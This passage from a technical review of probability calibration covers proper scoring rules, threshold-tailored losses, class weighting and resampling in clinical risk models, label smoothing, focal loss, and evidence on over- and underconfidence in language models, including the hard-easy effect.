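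The better fit depends on the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the correct decision for cases with x = 1 is yes, because their true probability is 0.80. The Brier fit leads to a yes, but the log-loss fit predicts 0.66 and leads to a no. At a threshold of 0.95, the correct decision is no for both x = 1 and x = 4. The log-loss fit leads to the correct decision for both, while the Brier fit predicts 0.995 at x = 4 and leads to a wrong yes. Each of these mistakes reduces expected utility by 0.05 per case, the difference between the true probability and the threshold.

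The conflict disappears if the model has one more adjustable parameter. With q = σ(a + βx), minimizing either loss gives a ≈ 1.12 and β ≈ 0.27, and the model predicts exactly 0.80 and 0.90.

Log loss did better near the top of the range in the example, but Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, found the reverse in speaker recognition, where a program decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. Their calibration map was also very limited, since it could only multiply a raw score by one number and add another. They fitted it to about 120 million scores and tested it on about 80 million trials from a 2012 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. The evaluation scored decisions at two high thresholds, which required the evidence to favour a match by roughly 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1.

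In Brümmer and Doddington's experiments, the Brier score gave a lower cost than log loss but was less well calibrated at lower thresholds. This happened because the Brier score concentrates its weight in a narrower range of log-odds than log loss does. Changing the relative weight of matches and non-matches shifts that range, so they could place most of the weight near the two thresholds that mattered. Boosting loss did very badly, which they attributed to outliers.

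An isotonic fit, which can take any rising shape, had a cost very similar to that of the best limited map. With this much data, a more flexible map did about as well as a carefully chosen loss.

### Tailoring the loss to a threshold

If only one threshold matters, the loss can concentrate its weight near it. Vinciotti and Hand (2003), in *Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes*, developed this idea for banks, which like simple scorecards but care mainly about customers near the line between granting and refusing a loan. Ordinary fitting adds up the errors over all customers, so the best overall fit can be poor near that line. Their method gives more weight to customers close to the line. The line's position is unknown at first, so the procedure estimates it, reweights the customers and repeats. Buja and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimising a proper loss whose weight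 function ω(c) is a bell-shaped hump around the threshold.

Hand and Vinciotti's test case, as Buja and colleagues recreated it, has two inputs that range from 0 to 1. The true probability depends only on a point's direction from the corner (0, 0), and rises from 0 along one axis to 1 along the other. All points with the same probability therefore lie on a straight line through the corner. The line for 0.5 rises at 45 degrees and the line for 0.3 at 27 degrees. In logistic regression, points with the same predicted probability also lie on a straight line, but these lines are always parallel.

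Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and fitted this model twice. With log loss, the fitted line for 0.3 was almost parallel to the true line for 0.5, so it ran in the wrong direction. With a beta-family weight centred on 0.3, the fitted line was close to the true line for 0.3, but this version of the model would estimate probabilities far from 0.3 poorly.

The gain was smaller on real data. Buja and colleagues took 724 cases from the Pima Indian diabetes data set and split them at random 400 times into 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. They fitted with log loss on half of the splits and with a loss whose weight was centred on 0.9 on the other half. The tailored loss led to clearly better decisions at a threshold of 0.95. Its advantage at 0.90 was on the border of statistical significance, and at 0.50 it did slightly worse than log loss.

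Tailoring has drawbacks even at the chosen threshold. A narrow weight makes less use of cases far from the threshold, so the fit depends on fewer data. Brümmer and Doddington warn that their results may not hold for small calibration sets, and that narrowly focused losses may increase overfitting in more complex models. The loss also stops being convex, so an optimiser can settle in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Buja and colleagues prove that, with a sigmoid output, a beta-family loss is convex only if α and β both lie between −1 and 0. Log loss just meets this condition, but the Brier score doesn't. Buja and colleagues argue that tailored fits can still be stable if the model's probabilities near the threshold are less extreme than the true ones, and suggest shrinking the model's coefficients a little to achieve this.

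People often use the same model with different thresholds. Sharma studies the case in which several distributions of thresholds are plausible and nobody knows which one applies. The loss has a fixed total weight to spread across the thresholds, and each threshold must get a minimum weight so that no part of the range goes untrained. The solution, the envelope loss, takes the highest of the distributions at each threshold, scales the result down, and raises any weight below the minimum to the minimum.

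For example, thresholds might be spread evenly either between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.75 and 1. If the loss's weight must total 2 and be at least 1 everywhere, the envelope loss has a weight of 1.75 in the lower interval, 3.5 in the upper one and 1 in the gap between them. Sharma proves that this choice gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regret from decisions is at most 1.14 times the regret in the loss under either distribution, compared with 2 times for the Brier score.

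A better guarantee did not reliably produce better decisions in Sharma's tests. The tests used a logistic regression with two inputs and synthetic data with known true probabilities, with 1,500 training cases and 20 repetitions. They compared log loss, the Brier score, the envelope loss and a loss weighted by the average of three threshold distributions. The table gives the average decision regret per case under the worst of the three distributions.

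| Worst-case decision regret, in thousandths | Model can express the truth | Model cannot express the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Average-weighted loss | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Envelope loss | 0.30 | 16.98 |

Log loss had the lowest average regret when the model could represent the true probabilities, though the differences were no larger than the uncertainty (a standard error of about 0.06 for each figure). The other three losses were about 4% better than log loss, and practically equal to one another, when the model could not represent them. That limitation raised the regret more than fiftyfold under every loss, so it mattered far more than the choice of loss. Sharma tested only these two settings and no neural networks.

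The guarantee also requires thresholds that are spread out. Suppose the true probability is slightly below a fixed threshold and the stated one slightly above it, each at a distance h. The wrong decision has a regret of h, but the regret in the loss is proportional to h², which is much smaller when h is small. So for any loss with a bounded weight, the decision regret at a single threshold can exceed any fixed multiple of the regret in the loss. The Brier score still gives a weaker bound, because the average decision regret at any threshold is at most the root-mean-square error of the stated probabilities. If that error is 0.05, the average regret is at most 0.05 per case, relative to decisions made with the true probabilities.

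### When minimising a loss gives calibration

A limited model could in principle be calibrated, because calibration requires less than knowing the true probability of every case. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimising a proper loss is not enough to achieve this, contrary to common belief, even for logistic regression with unlimited data.

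In the counterexample, the event happens in half of the cases, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. It doesn't happen in the other half, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1. The event therefore never happens if x is below −1, happens half the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. The best logistic fit under log loss is roughly σ(1.45x), which rises smoothly from 0.19 to 0.81 across the middle region. Events with a predicted probability of 0.80 happen 50% of the time, and those with 0.85 always happen. Predicting 0.5 for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but the log loss would be higher.

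What goes wrong is that a simple correction would lower the loss, and logistic regression can't make it. Changing every stated probability between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5 would help, for example. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by changing the stated probabilities after training, using only q and not the input. They allow only gradual corrections, in which the amount added to q changes no faster than q itself. For the Brier score, they prove that

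smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 smCE

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. If no such correction can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. In the other direction, a model with a small calibration error leaves little for a correction to gain. A similar result holds for log loss, with corrections to the logit instead of the probability.

A model can satisfy this condition and still be far from the true probabilities, because the condition only requires that corrections of this one kind can't improve the model. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large neural networks often meet it because a few extra layers could carry out any such correction, so training would probably have already found one that noticeably lowered the loss. This reasoning doesn't apply to logistic regression, which can't add layers.

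The condition concerns the loss on new cases, not on the training data. That may explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were badly calibrated. Their developers trained them to fit small data sets almost perfectly, so the training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Large language models see much of their training data only once, which keeps the two losses close. Błasiok and colleagues present this part as a heuristic explanation and have no proof that ordinary training of a deep network produces calibration.

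*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the meaning of a language model's answers. It measures the model's confidence by sampling many answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the share in the largest group. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on a set of questions but it gets only 60% right. It could lower its log loss by making every wording of its most common answer slightly less likely on those questions. To do so, it has to adjust the probabilities of the first token, so before it writes anything it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up with that answer.

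Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models, which have only been trained on next-token prediction, would be well calibrated when they answer directly in a word or a sentence. They predicted no such calibration after further training with a different objective, or when a model reasons at length first, because it then can't easily foresee its answer. In tests on four question sets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only the base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated. The link between calibration and the absence of a useful correction has been proved, but the prediction also depends on an unproved assumption that training removes every correction that is easy to learn.

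Even if training corrects every error that noticeably raises the loss, errors can remain in probability ranges where the model makes few predictions. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.95, but only 85% of those answers are right. Correcting this would lower the average Brier score by only 0.0001 and the average log loss by only 0.0007. For comparison, a model that states 0.80 on every answer and is right 80% of the time has a log loss of 0.50. Yet a company that accepts only the answers at 0.95 would get three times as many wrong answers as it expects.

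## Class weights, resampling and changed base rates

The losses discussed so far count every training case equally, but developers often change this when one outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model can be 99% accurate by calling everyone healthy. Developers may therefore give sick patients more weight in the loss, or resample the training data so that sick and healthy patients are equally common. Either step changes the probabilities the model learns. The change is small near 0 and 1 but can exceed 50 percentage points in between.

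### What a class weight does to the odds

Suppose the loss counts every positive case (one in which the event happened) k times. For cases with true probability η, the expected loss of stating q is then

kη L(1, q) + (1 − η) L(0, q)

Dividing by kη + 1 − η doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the two coefficients into probabilities that add up to 1. A proper loss is lowest when q equals the first of them, so the model learns

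q′ = kη / (kη + 1 − η)

In terms of odds, q′/(1 − q′) is k times η/(1 − η). The weight multiplies the odds by k, or adds ln k to the log-odds, whichever proper loss the developer uses. With k = 10:

| True probability | Learned probability | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 43 |
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 52 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 41 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9 |

The gap is widest at η = 1/(1 + √k), which is 0.24 here. Below that point q′ rises faster than η, and above it q′ rises more slowly.

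Solving for η gives the correction:

η = q′ / (q′ + k(1 − q′))

With k = 10, a stated 0.90 corresponds to a true probability of only 0.47. Someone who acts on uncorrected numbers of 0.50 or above is acting on true probabilities as low as 1/(1 + k), or 0.09. Class weights don't change the order of the cases, because q′ always rises with η. If a model can learn the true probabilities, a lower threshold therefore achieves everything that class weights would.

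Resampling has the same effect if it changes only the ratio of positive to negative cases. Including each positive case ten times, or keeping a random tenth of the negative ones, gives k = 10. If a share π of cases is positive, the two classes become equally common when k = (1 − π)/π, which is 9 at a base rate of 10% and 99 at 1%.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labelled as showing pneumonia. They trained neural networks with a weight of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 on positive cases and the remainder on negative ones, so k was 1, 9 or 99. At k = 99, an X-ray with a 1% probability of pneumonia should get a score of 0.50. Only the networks trained with equal weights produced calibrated scores. For the other two weightings, the calibration curves lay close to those the formula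 predicts, and the correction brought them back to the diagonal.

Caplin and colleagues prove that the corrected scores are calibrated if and only if replacing every instance of any one score with another wouldn't lower the model's weighted loss. Averaging each score over 80 networks helped to meet this condition, and they think the averaging probably explains why they saw none of the overconfidence common in single networks. Their curves also have only ten points, each pooling about 11,200 images, so they wouldn't show an error confined to the few highest-scoring images.

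### When the base rate changes after training

A model can become miscalibrated in the same way without any weighting, if the event is more or less common in use than it was in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an event happens, given a stated probability q, are

(share of positive cases that get q / share of negative cases that get q) × π/(1 − π)

where π is the base rate. If the base rate changes to π′ and the first factor stays the same, the odds change by the factor

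k = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a company's model is calibrated on test questions, of which it answers 80% correctly, but it answers only 50% of customers' questions correctly. The odds of a correct answer fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so k = 1/4. Accuracy then falls from 99% to 96% among answers with a stated confidence of 0.99, from 95% to 83% at 0.95, and from 60% to 27% at 0.60. If the company has a good estimate of the new base rate, it can correct the stated confidences without labelling answers at each confidence level.

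Brümmer and Doddington built this base-rate adjustment into their speaker recognition system. Its calibration step outputs the log-likelihood ratio, which measures only how strongly the recording favours a match. Adding the log-odds of a user's base rate gives the log-odds of a match, so users with different base rates can share one calibrated system.

The adjustment fails if the kinds of cases within a class change too. In the example, suppose that 47.5% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones had a confidence of 0.95 in the test. If the customers' questions also tend to mislead the model, 30% of its wrong answers might have that confidence. Out of 1,000 answers, half of them right, about 238 right answers and 150 wrong ones would then have a confidence of 0.95. About 61% of these would be right, while the formula gives 83%. No single value of k can correct this, because the odds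 have changed by different factors at different confidence levels.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it should stay the same if only the base rate has changed. A clear change in AUROC means that the simple correction is wrong. An unchanged AUROC is weaker evidence that the correction is right, because AUROC reflects only the order of the confidences.

### Resampling in clinical prediction

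Medical researchers commonly use three resampling methods. Random undersampling discards negative cases, and random oversampling duplicates positive ones. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial positive cases at random points between a real positive case and one of its nearest positive neighbours. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) counts 3,097 records that propose a SMOTE variant or a related method.

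In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested all three with logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with base rates of 1%, 10% or 30%, and balanced the classes in the training data. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the log-odds of every prediction to make the predictions right on average. If resampling only multiplies the odds by k, the intercept should be −ln k, which is −4.6, −2.2 and −0.85 at the three base rates. With resampling, the median intercepts were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, respectively. Without it, they were between −0.05 and 0.03.

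The same study used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of them malignant. The formula gives an intercept of −1.44, and the resampled models had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50. At a threshold of 0.50, the model trained without resampling detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Resampling raised detection of malignant tumours to about 70% and lowered correct classification of benign ones to about 76%. Keeping the model trained without resampling and lowering that model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave about the same results. The formula implies this, because 1/(1 + k) equals the base rate when the classes have been balanced.

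*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients and to several kinds of model, again with balanced classes. All three methods made the Brier score worse, by a median of 0.029 to 0.080. The models' intercepts also show where the odds formula holds. The table compares the formula with four of the models that had intercepts near zero before resampling.

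| Outcome and model | Base rate | Predicted intercept (−ln k) | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

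Undersampling stays close to the prediction in all four rows. Oversampling and SMOTE also stay close for logistic regression, but they can shift tree models by much less than predicted. Undersampling doesn't match the prediction everywhere in the study. For weekly low blood sugar, it gave boosted trees an intercept of −1.02, although the reported base rate of 9.6% implies −2.24. Some models were also poorly calibrated before any resampling, including one for cardiovascular death with an intercept of −3.30.

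The shifts are probably smaller because flexible tree models can isolate individual training cases. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves and predicts the share of positive cases in each leaf. If the tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one class, each share is either 0% or 100%, and duplicating a positive case doesn't change it. Class weights then have little effect for the same reason. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two kinds of tree ensemble on five public data sets and found that class weights raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058. SMOTE raised it to 0.061 and undersampling to 0.186.

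If the shift is smaller than ln k, subtracting ln k overcorrects. Liu applied the base-rate correction to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, and the average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On one data set, which predicts income from census records, it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. An isotonic fit on held-out cases lowered the average to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the correction failed because SMOTE creates new positive cases, which changes what positive cases look like as well as how common they are. This doesn't explain why the formula predicts the intercept so well for logistic regression with SMOTE, so the model's flexibility probably matters too.

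Undersampling discards data as well as changing the base rate, and the two effects on calibration are hard to separate. On Liu's most unbalanced data set, with 34 positive cases among 2,417, undersampling left about 50 training cases and raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small sample, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But balancing that sample also changed its base rate, so the comparison can't show which change raised the ECE. A small sample with the original base rate would be a better control.

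### Does resampling improve the ranking?

Defenders of resampling can accept all this and reply that the predicted probabilities are easy to correct afterwards. For them, the important question is whether the model learns to separate the classes better when the rare class makes up more of its training data. The odds formula can't answer that question, because it assumes that the model has already learned the true probabilities.

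In theory, a class weight can help a limited model. Suppose the developer trains with log loss, counts positive cases k times, and then applies the correction. The combined procedure amounts to minimising a different proper loss, whose threshold weight is that of log loss multiplied by

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

For k = 10 this factor is 9.2 at a threshold of 0.01, 5.3 at 0.10, 1.8 at 0.50 and 1.1 at 0.90. Training therefore puts more emphasis on getting low probabilities right, at the expense of high ones, which is useful if the decisions that matter have low thresholds. Brümmer and Doddington's reweighting of matches and non-matches used the same effect for high thresholds. With log loss, the peak of the threshold weight moved only about half as far in log-odds as the class weight did, and the threshold weight became more spread out. With the Brier score, the peak moved nearly as far as the class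 weight.

Whether resampling improves ranking depends on the algorithm. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found no improvement for logistic regression, where the median AUROC was never higher with resampling than without it. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) ran a broader simulation, with 18 scenarios and 30 combinations of algorithm and resampling method. When 2% of cases were positive, every resampling method improved ranking for random forests and support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary) but worsened it for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. For logistic regression, undersampling worsened ranking and the other methods had no effect. Two algorithms with built-in undersampling ranked cases less well than plain logistic regression at every base rate tested.

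On real patients, Andersen and colleagues found median changes in AUROC between −0.01 and −0.002. They report one clear gain, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and a second ranking measure, which focuses on the share of flagged cases that are real, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

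Liu's results are more favourable. SMOTE raised average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, and class weights raised it to 0.861 with hardly any loss of calibration. But after recalibration the SMOTE models had an AUROC of 0.848, slightly below the models without resampling. Part of the loss came from setting aside 30% of the training data to fit the recalibration. Many papers propose improved versions of SMOTE, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* finds that the new method had the higher AUROC in 83% of the comparisons that had a winner. But these comparisons are with plain SMOTE, so they don't show whether resampling is better than leaving the data unaltered.

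Carriero and colleagues also tested a simple repair that shifts all log-odds by a constant, as the formula does, but with the constant estimated from data. This removed the average error, but where resampling had also made predictions too extreme or not extreme enough, they stayed that way. Even after the repair, resampled models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in only a few cases, all random forests or support vector machines. Resampling is therefore worth trying with those algorithms if ranking is poor, provided the developer compares the result with a model trained on unaltered data and recalibrates on cases with the real base rate. There is little reason to use it with logistic regression.

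### Label smoothing

Some training methods bend the calibration curve even when the classes are balanced. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, to discourage overconfidence. With two classes and a smoothing parameter ε, the targets are 1 − ε/2 and ε/2. A proper loss is then lowest at the average target,

q′ = (1 − ε)η + ε/2

With the common choice ε = 0.1, this confines the output to the range from 0.05 to 0.95. An event that is certain gets 0.95, and one with a true probability of 0.90 gets 0.86. A company that accepts answers only at 0.97 or above would reject every answer from a model that had minimised this loss, even the correct ones. An imperfectly trained model might still exceed 0.95 on some cases, but because of errors in fitting rather than extra certainty.

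The correction is η = (q′ − ε/2)/(1 − ε). It stretches the range only slightly, but it makes small errors near the top matter more. With ε = 0.1, outputs of 0.940 and 0.949 correspond to true probabilities of 0.989 and 0.999, or one failure in 90 and one in 900. With K classes, the highest possible output is 1 − ε + ε/K, which is 0.925 for a question with four options at the same ε.

### Focal loss

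Focal loss dates from 2017, when researchers proposed it for detecting objects in images, where most of the picture is background. It multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right outcome:

L(1, q) = −(1 − q)^γ ln q

L(0, q) = −q^γ ln(1 − q)

When γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary log loss. When γ = 2, a positive case with a predicted probability of 0.90 contributes only 1% of its usual loss, so raising the prediction from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss very little.

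Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss still leads to the right choice of class but isn't proper for any γ above 0. They also derive the exact relation between the true probability and the one that minimises the loss. For two classes it is

η/(1 − η) = [q/(1 − q)] × φ(1 − q)/φ(q)

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ v (1 − v)^(γ − 1) ln v

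A class weight multiplies the odds by a constant, but here the factor depends on q. At γ = 2, the true odds are twice the stated odds when q = 0.60 and 42 times when q = 0.90.

| True probability | Stated after label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | Stated after focal loss (γ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

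With two classes, the minimiser of focal loss is underconfident except at probabilities of 0, 0.50 and 1. With more classes, it is underconfident whenever the highest probability is above 0.50. It can be overconfident only when the highest probability is low, which requires many classes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found overconfidence with 1,000 classes, and with as few as five when γ was 0.03 or less.

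Focal loss can still improve the calibration of a real network, because the underconfidence it causes may offset overconfidence from overfitting. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The value of γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for a network with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. It rose to 3 when they trained the largest network on a tenth of the data. The exact correction made the largest network's calibration worse on CIFAR-10, since it removed the underconfidence and left the overconfidence. On a larger set of house-number photographs, where overfitting was less of a problem, the correction greatly reduced ECE. In further tests on 30 data sets, focal loss gave worse calibration than log loss on most, and the correction made the two comparable.

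## Where language models are well and badly calibrated

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers rarely publish calibration results for their language models, so the evidence comes mainly from outside researchers, who have mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. These models were overconfident on average, but the size and even the direction of the error varied with question difficulty.

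### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six question sets. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. Four of the sets are quizzes or exams: science questions (SciQ), reading questions from the SAT (SAT-EN), true-or-false trivia (BoolQ) and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT-AR). In HaluEval, the models rated answers supplied by the researchers, about half of them deliberately false. In LifeEval, they predicted how long people would live. The table averages the results over the 11 models.

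| Question set | Average confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | 69% | 52% |

On the two easiest sets, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. The logic puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others, which the average across models doesn't show. Four models got at least 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. OpenAI's o3 answered 97% correctly with an average confidence of 82%, so it was 15 points underconfident. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered 38% correctly with an average confidence of 90%, so it was 51 points overconfident.

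Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found a similar pattern in nine somewhat older models on three sets of factual questions. As GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% on the hardest set to 56% and 90% on the others, its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.315 and 0.071. When the questions in the hardest set came with four possible answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.037.

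On the easiest set, the four options raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 95.5% but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara attributes the increase in ECE to inflated confidence, but at least part of the 8.3-point error must be underconfidence, because a model that is right 95.5% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.5 points on average. Michael and colleagues also found underconfidence on their easy sets.

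Newer models can also be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average confidence of 88% on trivia questions but answered only 46% correctly. On a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, its confidence was 74% and its accuracy 83%. These figures may be unreliable because the paper gives a spread of confidence for this model that is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, so the software may have misread some responses.

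### How one weakness produces both errors

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For a guess g and a margin r, it is

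Σᵢ Sᵢ dᵢ, over all ages i from g − r to g + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and dᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. Since this gives a probability for every guess, the comparison doesn't depend on how many guesses happen to come true.

With a margin of one year, the models were overconfident. Their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in people in 1977.

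Both errors arise because confidence changes too little with difficulty. From the hardest to the easiest margin, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. If a is the true probability and c the average confidence, the straight line through these two results is

c = 0.29 + 0.56a

Confidence equals the true probability at a = 0.66. The models are overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones, so lowering every stated confidence by the same amount can't fix the problem. Subtracting 20 points would reduce the error on the hardest questions from about 25 points to 5, but increase it on the easiest from about 12 points to 32.

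### The same model with a different curve

Because of the hard-easy effect, a calibration curve depends on the mix of questions. When easy and hard questions receive the same stated confidence q, r(q) is the average of their accuracies, weighted by the number of each.

Suppose a model's answers at 0.90 confidence are right 97% of the time on easy questions and 75% of the time on hard ones. A company tests the model on mostly easy questions, so that 80% of the answers at 0.90 are to easy questions. Accuracy at 0.90 is then 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 75%, or about 93%, and the model seems slightly underconfident. If customers ask harder questions, so that only 40% of the answers at 0.90 are to easy ones, accuracy at 0.90 falls to about 84%. The same model is now overconfident at 0.90 because the mix of questions has changed.

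Average overconfidence across several question sets depends on which sets are included and how they are weighted. If Michael and colleagues' six sets counted equally, average confidence would be 80% and accuracy 73%, a gap of seven percentage points instead of nine. If only SciQ and SAT-EN questions were used, almost all the models would look underconfident. A single figure for a model's overconfidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used.

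### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. Because confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, it rises and falls with accuracy, but by less.

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly but can't tell the two kinds apart. If both kinds are equally common, the most accurate confidence it can state is 70% for every answer. It is then perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but 20 percentage points overconfident on the hard questions and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones. If the model can partly tell the two kinds apart, these gaps shrink but don't disappear. A hard-easy effect between groups of questions therefore doesn't prove that the model is miscalibrated on the whole set.

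Some evidence suggests that models have a poor sense of difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the hardest tasks, but below that level their difficulty ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring to a problem also hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

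But missing information can't fully explain the LifeEval results, because the question includes the margin, which largely determines the difficulty. A model that is only 34% confident when it has to guess the year of someone's death almost exactly has failed to use that information.

Regression to the mean also doesn't explain why confidence is too high overall. In the example with two kinds of questions, the errors cancel and average confidence equals average accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that average confidence exceeded average accuracy by nine points. They attribute part of this gap to the number of hard questions in their sets, and part to models missing relevant facts without any sign that they are missing them.

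The way researchers define difficulty can also create the effect artificially. If they call a question hard because the model got it wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident on hard questions, since its confidence in those answers was above zero. LifeEval avoids this by taking difficulty from the life tables.

Random variation in a model's stated confidence can also make its highest and lowest numbers too extreme. If the confidence would differ from one attempt to the next, some of the answers with the highest confidence got a high number by chance, so the accuracy of these answers will tend to be lower than stated. For the same reason, events given a very low probability will tend to happen more often than stated.

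### Reasoning models and round numbers

Five of the 11 models are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Michael and colleagues call the other six chat models, though they prompted them to reason briefly on every set except HaluEval. On LifeEval, the two groups' guesses were about equally good, but the reasoning models were much better calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

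The table also gives the slope of the hard-easy effect, which is how much overconfidence grows as difficulty increases. Difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the achievable probability, and a slope of 1 means confidence hardly falls.

| Model | Type | ECE | Hard-easy slope | Confidences in multiples of 5% | Strong signs of memorised life tables |
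| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.025 | 0.09 | 18% | 71% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.029 | 0.19 | 70% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.031 | 0.05 | 29% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.040 | 0.18 | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.063 | 0.33 | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.085 | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.098 | 0.19 | 49% | 35% |
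| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.124 | 0.78 | 100% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.142 | 0.94 | 100% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.185 | 0.87 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.267 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The last column complicates the comparison. The life tables are public, and three of the five reasoning models often used specific values from them. Their good calibration on LifeEval may reflect this knowledge more than an ability to judge their own answers. But memorisation doesn't explain the whole contrast, because among responses with no sign of it, the slope was still 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.99 for Claude Haiku 3.

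The advantage of reasoning models also doesn't hold on every task. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence, but only 52% of its answers were right, the worst result of all 11 models. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 81% confidence and 42% accuracy.

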